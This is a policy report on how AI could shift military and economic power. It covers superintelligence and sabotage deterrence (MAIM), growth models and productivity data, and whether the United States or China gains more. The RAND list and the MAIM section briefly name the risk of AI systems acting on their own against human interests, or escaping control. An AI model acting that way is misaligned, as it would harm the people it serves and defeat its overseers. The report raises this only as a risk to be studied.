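AI could concentrate military power if the leader gains a decisive advantage before anyone catches up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect such an advantage to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state with what they call "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's infrastructure might make this possible.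 A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm its rivals completely, which would require something like a way to find every missile submarine or a defence that stopped every missile. They list these weapons as possibilities, and no one is known to have them.

Whether a six-month lead is decisive depends on how fast the leader's research is advancing. If the output of a state's military research doubles every year and its rival stays six months behind, the leader's output is about 1.4 times the rival's. If AI made output double every month, the same lead would be a 64-fold advantage. People who expect a decisive lead generally expect AI to speed up its own development in this way.

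But research adds to military strength only after a new design has been tested and produced and soldiers have learned to use it. If that takes five years, a rival who learns of the design after six months has four and a half years to respond. A pure software weapon would avoid much of this delay, so cyber operations are the most plausible route to a sudden advantage.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025), takes both possibilities seriously. Artificial general intelligence is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mitre and Predd ask what governments should do if it arrives and causes one or more of the following:

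- a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a sudden, decisive advantage
- a slower shift in the military and economic balance
- help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act on their own against human interests
- instability caused by states' fear of falling behind

Mitre and Predd point out that, apart from nuclear weapons, breakthroughs have seldom changed the military balance immediately, and that an institution's culture and procedures usually matter more than being first. This agrees with Horowitz. They also warn that a policy aimed at one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes its programme to avoid losing the race gives its rivals more reason to panic.

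The evidence from 2026 fits a gradual shift in military power better than the sudden arrival of a decisive weapon. Small groups gained skills in hacking, targeting and software that only larger organisations used to have, while the United States kept the best models and far more money and hardware to use with them. AI can therefore make weak actors more dangerous without making them equal to strong ones. But this evidence comes from models well short of superintelligence, so it cannot rule out the kind of lead that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

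### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that expected a rival to gain such a lead might try to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance, and that the threat of sabotage will discourage such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

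Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state builds superintelligence and controls it, the others are at its mercy, and if it loses control, they may suffer along with it. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and they could do so by secretly degrading a training run or by hacking or bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and claim that it already exists among the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, let one another see into their data centres, and build them far from cities. Separately, they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

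A simple calculation shows how much the threat has to achieve. Let V be what a state would gain from dominance, C what it would lose if rivals wrecked its project, and q the probability that they succeed. The bid is a bad bet only if qC is greater than (1 − q)V, which means that q must exceed

V / (V + C)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage. If dominance is worth nine times as much as the project, the threshold is 90 percent. But rivals succeed only if they notice the project, decide to attack it and do enough damage. If each of these steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of successful sabotage is only about 51 percent.

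Most criticisms of MAIM concern one of these steps. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could reliably tell how close a rival is. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a better training method. A government that relies on such evidence might miss a real bid for dominance or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Letting rivals inspect data centres would help them monitor the facilities, but would help less with detecting new training methods.

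The decision to attack is also harder under MAIM than under mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, perhaps against another nuclear power, because of something its rival might soon be able to do. AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious point at which to start a war. In their reply to the proposal, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

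Sabotage may also only cause a delay. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows and damaged centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that may take years to replace, but the owner could keep copies of the model weights elsewhere and continue with whatever chips were left.

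Supporters of MAIM can reply that delay is valuable. A rival six months behind needs to set the leader back by only six months to catch up, and it could attack again later. This reply is fair as long as the leading project depends on a few very large data centres. It becomes weaker as training gets cheaper, because a state could then spread the work over a larger number of smaller sites, and its rivals would have to find and disable them all.

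## How much AI could add to world output

A state pays for its armed forces out of what its economy produces, so AI could change national power through growth even if it made no difference in battle. Economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise American productivity by at most about 0.66 percent over ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give about even odds that AI will automate most work by the end of this century and push world growth above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at its current growth rate of roughly 3 percent.

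Acemoglu estimates what firms will save in the next decade by using AI tools for some of their tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could do almost any job. Both estimates could be right if AI adds to output slowly over the next decade and later replaces most workers.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work that AI affects within ten years by the average cost saving on that work. This method follows from Hulten's theorem, which applies to small improvements. For example, if deliveries make up 10 percent of an economy's costs and become 20 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 2 percent.

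For the share of work, Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20 percent of American work, by value, was exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of this work within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all work. For the saving, he took an average of 27 percent less labour from experiments with early AI tools. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is then

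0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

For an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than world output, this comes to $660 billion a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and judge.

Both inputs are out of date. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, and the experiments predate AI agents. The saving can be updated using data on programmers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that programmers who had adopted all the latest AI tools recorded 180 percent more changes to their code but published only 30 percent more finished releases. If they worked the same hours as before, each change took 64 percent less labour and each release 23 percent less. Converting these figures to total costs as Acemoglu does gives a saving of about 34 percent per change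 but only 12 percent per release.

| Assumption | Share of work | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as much work | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Both doubled | 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| All exposed work, saving per release | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| All exposed work, saving per code change | 20% | 34% | 6.8% |

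The last two rows apply results from programming to all exposed work, which is generous because AI is further along in programming than in most other fields. Even so, the highest figure is only about 0.7 percentage points a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a similar figure by questioning some of Acemoglu's inputs, so two careful estimates that use much the same method can differ tenfold.

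Whatever values are chosen for its two inputs, the method also can't capture a lasting rise in growth from faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although heavier use of computing in research might double productivity growth. Speeding up discovery could raise growth for as long as the discoveries continue, whereas making reports cheaper to write saves money only once.

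### How growth could feed on itself

The number of human workers grows slowly however rich an economy becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is that AI would remove this limit, and it needs five premises:

- AI can do most or all of the work that people do, about as well as they do it.
- Companies can use their output to buy more AI workers.
- An AI worker costs little compared with what it produces.
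- The economy invests a large enough share of its output in AI workers and the equipment they need.
- No law or scarce input, such as land or energy, holds production back.

If all five are true, more output buys more AI workers, who produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the speed of this loop with a standard equation:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers (human or AI), K is other capital such as buildings and machines, and A is productivity, which they hold constant. Let c be the cost of an AI worker in dollars and s the share of output that the economy invests. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

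c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000

If a fifth of output is invested, an AI worker may cost no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the cost at $15,000, assuming that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, that AI software could be as efficient as the brain, and that computing costs what it did in 2023.

The result is sensitive to this cost, because growth in the equation is proportional to s/c^0.7. If an AI worker costs $150,000, growth is about 6 percent a year. If it costs $1,500, growth is about 150 percent. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by at least a factor of ten, so we can't tell from the equation alone whether to expect a strong boom or explosive growth. Cheaper chips would raise growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect chips to keep improving before anyone builds such an AI.

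They also leave out several costs. Many jobs would need a robot as well as a program, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. Buying millions of AI workers would push up the price of chips. Chips also have to be replaced, and if 30 percent of the stock wore out every year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of its output instead of 20 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries generally have not.

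AI researchers would strengthen the loop. Suppose an economy doubles its capital, including its AI workers. If production can be copied, output doubles. More research also raises productivity, though ideas get harder to find. American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of about 2^0.32, or 1.25. Together, these effects would multiply output by 2.5, and the next doubling would come sooner. Growth would accelerate even if doubling capital alone less than doubled output, as long as it raised output by more than 60 percent.

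The premise about laws and scarce inputs is hard to test in advance. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would be giving up so much by imposing it. They note that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated both bans. But AI would face limits on land, energy and construction everywhere at once, and smuggling can't get around those. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that AI can do most human work, because the loop runs much more slowly if people still have to do an essential part of the job.

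### The work that remains

Suppose 100 people make a product that needs one unit of design and one unit of assembly, and each person can do one unit of either. Fifty people design, fifty assemble, and they make 50 products. Then AI does all the design for free. If all 100 people now assemble, they make 100 products, twice as many as before, and better AI design can't raise output further. If the designers can't learn assembly, output stays at 50.

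Economists call assembly a weak link in this example, because it limits the whole. Agriculture shows how weak links affect a real economy. Machines made farming so productive that food became cheap, and farming's share of the economy shrank while the share of services that are harder to automate grew. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, says growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

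In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do only a tiny part of the work, but growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the everyday example of a computer that can do a difficult calculation instantly but still needs a person to decide which calculation is worth doing.

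How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, as in the example. At one or above, no task is a hard limit. If people still do a fraction f of the tasks, everything else becomes free and unlimited, and σ is below one, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu implies that output rises by a factor of

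(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks people still do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 464 times | 10,000 times |

The bottleneck argument is therefore strong if half of all work needs people, but much weaker if only a tenth does. A tenfold rise spread over 30 years is growth of about 8 percent a year, and even a hundredfold rise would count as explosive only if it took less than about 18 years. The formula also assumes that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks and that AI's output on automated tasks is unlimited, and neither assumption is likely to be fully true.

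In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth does explode if AI automates every task in production or research. Even a superintelligent program might add little to output if physical work remained essential, but it could also invent robots good enough to do that work. The dispute is mostly about how soon the last essential tasks will be automated.

Jones and Tonetti estimate from American history that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Extending the historical pattern gives growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would accelerate until the model's output became infinite around 2060, at which point the model could no longer describe a real economy. For their data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over,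 a step they call "heroic", and they label the results preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that growth is only 13 percent by 2040 even in the fastest scenario, and expects at least 30 percent because automation will come sooner. History can't settle this because no earlier machine could do most kinds of mental work, but it does give a reason for caution. People in 1950 who saw how fast computers were improving could easily have expected much faster growth than followed.

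### Telling the models apart

Some predictions of the three models can already be compared with data. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which will be hard to see in national statistics. If weak links dominate, large gains on single tasks should lead to smaller gains in the finished product, and labour should keep a large share of income. In the explosive model, growth keeps accelerating, AI does whole jobs without help, and labour's share of income falls.

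Slow growth today is only weak evidence against the explosive growth model, because AI does not yet replace most workers. Stronger evidence would be an industry whose output barely rose even though AI could do nearly all of its work.

### Code written and software shipped

Programming comes closest to such a test. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. The table shows programmers' average activity after they adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

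| Stage of work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Recorded changes to code (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at almost every stage, as the weak-link model predicts. Other people still have to review the code, fit it into a larger program and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort across stages of programming. This is lower than the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu considered plausible, but their range is for labour and capital in the whole American economy.

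Getting people to use the software is harder still. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less on Google Play and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The data can't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them.

The study was not an experiment, so its result could instead reflect programmers adopting AI just when they are about to be busy. The researchers found no such effect when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, while other studies found gains of 35 to 40 percent. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may well save the most.

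This is the best evidence so far for bottlenecks, but it covers the tools of 2022 to 2026. An agent that could reliably review code and manage releases would remove some of the weak links the study measured. Even the smallest gain, 30 percent more releases from the same programmers, would be remarkable in most industries.

### Profits

A 2025 report by Nanda, an AI initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that 95 percent of 52 organisations had earned no return on their AI projects, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. This is the most widely quoted figure on profits from AI, but a sample of 52 is too small to describe the economy, and many of the projects were probably too new to have paid off.

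Profit is also a poor measure of what AI adds to output. If every accountancy firm uses AI to cut its costs by a fifth, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so customers gain and profits stay the same. Conversely, a firm that uses AI to win its rivals' customers can raise its profits without adding to total output. Low returns are still evidence against the idea that AI already replaces whole workers cheaply, because the first firms to do that should make large profits before their competitors catch up.

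Electricity and computers also took decades to transform business. They were general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries but deliver their full benefits only after firms reorganise around them. Both Acemoglu and a more optimistic economist would therefore expect poor early returns.

### National productivity

US output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was almost 5 percent above the old trend. That difference is about seven times the gain Acemoglu expects from AI in a decade.

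Most of that gain probably has causes other than AI. The faster growth began about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, whereas total factor productivity measures only the gain beyond that. In an analysis cited by Mint, Goldman Sachs found the improvement concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting. These industries have good uses for AI, but they had also invested heavily in older software, and Goldman thought it too early to credit AI with all of the improvement.

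US productivity growth is not clearly speeding up either. It was 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 2.8 percent a quarter later, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 put it at 2.2 percent. By the third quarter it was 2.1 percent. These rates are healthy, but they don't look like the start of explosive growth.

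The statistics are also too noisy to detect an effect as small as Acemoglu's. The bureau first reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and later revised this to 2.1 percent. That revision is ten times as large as the 0.07 points a year he expects. National data could show that his estimate is far too low but can't confirm it.

### Jobs and wages

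The American economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, even though output grew strongly. AI replacing workers could produce this pattern, but economists also blamed trade and immigration policies, which reduced both the demand for workers and the supply, The Business Times reports. Some firms were holding back on hiring because they were unsure how many people they would need after investing in AI, so AI may have slowed hiring there without yet replacing workers.

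National data for September 2026 showed no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. Employers hired 5.4 million people and dismissed 1.6 million, both little changed, while job openings rose. Employment could still have fallen among young workers without visibly changing the national totals, because a firm can stop recruiting beginners long before it dismisses anyone. If beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI made up 2 percent of the workforce, losing a fifth of those jobs would reduce total employment by only 0.4 percent. A fair test would compare young and older workers in the same jobs at the same firms, since a weak economy or a new immigration rule could affect hiring even without AI.

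Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fits the view that machines are replacing people better than it fits the simulation in which labour keeps two-thirds of income. But the share has been falling slowly since about 2000, so AI cannot have started the decline.

### The investment boom

Building data centres adds to output whether or not anybody uses them well. Suppose American companies spend $300 billion more on data centres this year than last year, in an economy of $30 trillion. If everything they buy is made at home, this adds one percentage point to growth. If half the money goes on imported chips, it adds half a point, because imports count towards another country's output. If the companies spend the same total next year, they add nothing to growth, because spending has not risen. A boom can therefore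 raise growth for a few years and then stop doing so, even if companies never cut their spending.

Building data centres can also raise measured productivity before AI saves its users any time. The work needs little labour for each dollar spent, so the part done domestically tends to raise average output per hour. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and The Business Times reports that spending on AI was the likely cause. Gains from using AI would instead show up in hospitals, shops and offices that produced more with the same staff and equipment.

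The boom supports one part of the argument for explosive growth, that people will put enormous sums into AI if they expect it to be profitable. But the feedback loop in that argument also requires AI to earn enough to buy the next round of chips. In 2026 much of the money still came from investors and from older businesses such as advertising and online retail. If investors lost patience, construction and growth would slow, but firms could keep using the data centres already built. Many internet companies failed after the boom of the late 1990s, yet the technology they had invested in continued to raise productivity.

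## Which countries gain economic power

AI shifts economic power only if it makes some countries' economies grow by a larger proportion than others. Political scientists have two main theories about which country gains most from a new technology. In one theory, it is the country that dominates the new industry, and in the other, it is the country that uses the technology across its whole economy.

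### Dominating an industry or spreading a technology

The older view, leading-sector theory, holds that a few new industries, such as textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth, grow much faster than the rest. The country that innovates first in them earns monopoly-like profits and turns its lead into wider power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, describes the historical pattern as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Applied to AI, the theory implies that the country with the best models and chips would gain the most power.

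Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that they go to the country that spreads the technology most effectively, even if another country invented it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that almost every industry could use such a technology. Spreading it that widely takes decades, so being first by a year or two matters little.

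A hypothetical example shows where the two theories disagree. Countries A and B each produce $10 trillion a year. A's companies build all the world's AI and earn $100 billion a year in profit from foreign customers, but A uses AI for only 5 percent of its work. B rents A's models and uses them for 20 percent. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 15 percent after fees, A gains 0.75 percent of its output from using AI and 1 percent from selling it, for a total of 1.75 percent, while B gains 3 percent. A would gain more than B only if its foreign profits exceeded $225 billion.

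Open-weight models make it harder to profit from selling access to AI, because any hosting company can offer them. The closer their capabilities are to those of the best closed models, the more a country's economic gains depend on using AI rather than selling it.

### Ding's historical cases

Ding compares three periods. The table follows the account in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) to which Ding also contributed.

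| Period | Leader in new industries | Country that gained or kept economic leadership | What spread widely there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Britain | Mechanisation and the factory system |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers |

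Britain's rise fits both theories, so the other two cases matter more. German chemists made many of the discoveries, but American companies applied basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan's electronics firms beat their American rivals in several markets, yet computers did not change Japanese services enough to raise productivity on a large scale.

Ding's explanation is "skill infrastructure", his term for the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant inventors can create a technology, but every factory or hospital that adopts it needs someone who can adapt it to the work done there. Mechanics' institutes taught such skills in evening lectures in industrial Britain, and universities taught them through computer science degrees in the computer age. Ding also tested the idea statistically by comparing software engineering skills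 with the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

### Objections to the theory

Only two of the historical cases distinguish between the theories, and the United States came out ahead in both. It also had more people than Germany or Japan, which could explain part of its success. In the roundtable, David Kang argues that Japan never had much chance of matching the American economy, but that China could match it with a quarter of the American output per person, because it has about four times as many people.

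Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and cites Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person. China's GDP is about 65 percent of America's, but its score is only about 11 percent of America's. For Japan in the early 1990s, Ding gives 71 percent of American GDP and 85 percent of American GDP per person. Those two figures must use different prices, because Japan had only about half as many people as the United States. Japan's score was about the same as America's if the GDP figure is right, or 36 percent of it if the per-person figure is. Adjusting for China's lower prices would also raise China's score considerably, so the comparison doesn't settle whether China is a weaker challenger than Japan was.

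Drezner objects that the theory is better at explaining the past than at guiding policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and few politicians plan for gains that may arrive decades later. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. The first part of the objection seems weak for AI, which already has uses in programming, medicine, intelligence and many other fields. The long delay is a harder problem, because a government could follow Ding's advice for years without knowing whether it was working.

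Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions spread technology well. Otherwise the reasoning could be circular, with a country's schools counted as good because the technology spread there. They also ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If a model could install itself in a firm's systems and reorganise the work, a country would need fewer engineers and the skills advantage would shrink. The tools of 2026 cannot yet do this. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers' gains from AI shrank at the stages where other people had to review and release the code, so human skill was still a bottleneck.

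In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank, Ding said that his book examines how technology contributed to Britain's lead in productivity, assuming that technology drove that lead. He said he was not trying to fully explain why Britain became a great power.

### What the theories predict for the United States and China

Both theories currently favour the United States. On the leading-sector view, its advantages are the best models, the most valuable technology companies and the leading designer of AI chips. Ding thinks it is better placed because its computer scientists and AI specialists work throughout the economy, while China lags in software engineering skills and in businesses' use of computing.

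China's position looks stronger when measured by research. CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners* reports that China receives almost 70 percent of the world's AI patents and that its organisations employ about 37 percent of top AI researchers, while American ones employ 32 percent. A leading-sector theorist would take these figures as a warning. Ding would give them less weight, because patents measure invention and a few thousand top researchers are weak evidence of how skilled ordinary engineers are.

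Kang is more optimistic about China, citing Ding's own book, which attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to greater efficiency rather than more workers and equipment. A country that became more efficient so quickly may also be good at adopting AI. But much of that growth came as China moved workers out of farming and took up methods that richer countries already used, so it is not a close parallel to adopting AI.

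If Chinese developers overtook American ones while Chinese businesses remained slow to use AI, leading-sector theory would predict a shift of power to China. Ding's theory would predict little change, especially if American firms could download the Chinese models.

They also lead to different policies. Ding thinks American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China and too little about training people to use them. He calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who would add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

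### Who has the computing power

According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of linked graphics processors) as of May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the European think tank CFG, puts the European Union's share of AI computing at 5 to 6 percent. If the estimates are comparable, all other countries together had about 5 percent.

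These figures may not be fully comparable. CFG also cites a report that puts US computing capacity at seventeen times the EU's, while shares of 75 and 5.5 percent imply a ratio of about fourteen. Such counts depend on which data centres researchers know about, and companies and governments have reasons to keep some secret. The figures also predate most of the construction of 2026.

A country's share of AI data centres does not show who controls them. CFR describes a very large data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi as a joint venture of the Emirati company G42 with Microsoft and OpenAI. A count by location would credit it to the United Arab Emirates, although American companies have a say in running it. Nor does a country's share show how much its firms use AI, since a firm in Kenya can rent computing in Virginia and use AI heavily even if Kenya has no AI data centres.

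Private AI investment is also concentrated in the United States, where the 2024 total was nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion and twenty-four times Britain's $4.5 billion. The overall gap with China is probably smaller, because the Chinese government spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which would become a major advantage if electricity, rather than chips, limited the growth of data centres.

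### Who uses AI

The ranking changes completely when it is based on use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the quarter. This section takes Microsoft's second-quarter figures from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

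| Country or group | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

For the Emirates, 凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent in the second quarter as well. That is the first-quarter figure, so RYT9's is probably right.

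The United States ranks only 21st in AI adoption, behind several countries that build no leading models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leaders' high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. The ranking supports Ding's point that inventing a technology and using it are separate achievements. Even very large gains in a small economy barely change the global balance of power, so high adoption doesn't mean the Emirates will become a great power.

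Microsoft counts a person as an AI user if they visited any of 19 AI tools at least once in the period, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, so a single visit counts as much as daily use. The estimates come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products. The company adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population, but The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* notes that they only partly capture use on Apple devices.

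Data for China, Russia and Iran are especially limited. Microsoft put China at 16.4 percent in the first quarter, while official Chinese statistics have given much higher figures. So Microsoft's estimates are least reliable for the comparison that matters most to the two theories. They are also unreliable for much of Africa. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values because Microsoft uses a regional average where it lacks data.

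Ding's theory is about how deeply businesses use a technology, which a count of individual users doesn't measure. The European Central Bank asked more than 5,000 firms about this in late 2025. According to CFR, 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. A yes-or-no survey would have shown only that over 70 percent of these firms used AI. The firms most often said a lack of skills held them back, which fits Ding's mechanism.

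### Chinese models abroad

China may be gaining influence through its open-weight models even if relatively few people in China use AI. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. According to CFG, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that DeepSeek is gaining ground in Africa.

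Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model, since a company can serve millions of customers from one copy. The count also leaves out closed models, which nobody can download. China's 41 percent share of downloads therefore doesn't measure its share of the world AI market.

It is also unclear how much China earns from this. Just Security argues that the country whose models become the basis for other people's software will collect the profits and shape technical standards. But a Singaporean developer that uses Qwen pays Alibaba only if it also buys Alibaba's cloud services. China seems more likely to gain influence over standards than large profits, and even that influence would weaken if developers could easily switch to another model.

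### Whether cheap models help poor countries catch up

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 12.6 in the second. In proportional terms, though, use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2 percent) than in the North (4.7 percent). At its recent pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

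Cheaper models should help poor countries more than rich ones in one respect. AI replaces or speeds up labour, and labour costs less in a poor country, so an expensive model may save no money there. Suppose AI cuts an hour of office work to half an hour, and a closed model costs $2 for the job while an open one costs $0.50. The wages and shares of work below are invented for the example.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
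|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $30 | $3 |
| Saving with the closed model | $13 (43%) | None; it would lose $0.50 |
| Saving with the open model | $14.50 (48%) | $1 (33%) |
| Share of all work, by cost, that can use AI | 10% | 3% |
| Gain to the economy with the closed model | 4.3% | 0% |
| Gain to the economy with the open model | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The open model narrows the difference in gains from 4.3 to 3.8 percentage points, but the poor country still falls further behind than it would if nobody had AI. To keep up, it would have to use the open model for about 14.5 percent of its work, almost five times as much as in the example.

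The share of work that can use AI therefore matters more than the price of the model. CFR notes that rich countries have more jobs that AI could automate. Microsoft attributes the North–South gap to unequal access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills, and a free model provides none of these. Open weights can help more with language, since a local team can fine-tune a model on text in a language that the developer neglected. Attitudes are probably not the main obstacle. In an Ipsos survey that CFR describes, people in emerging economies were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their economies, and people in advanced ones the most pessimistic.

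Cheap AI could also take away work that poor countries sell abroad. A company that pays a foreign contractor $3 for an hour of data entry would stop if a model could do all of that work for $0.50. If such exports made up 2 percent of a poor country's economy and half of them disappeared, the loss would cancel the 1 percent gain in the table, at least until the workers found other jobs. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote with the Carnegie Endowment after a June 2026 workshop, lists this loss of value in global supply chains among poorer countries' main worries about AI.

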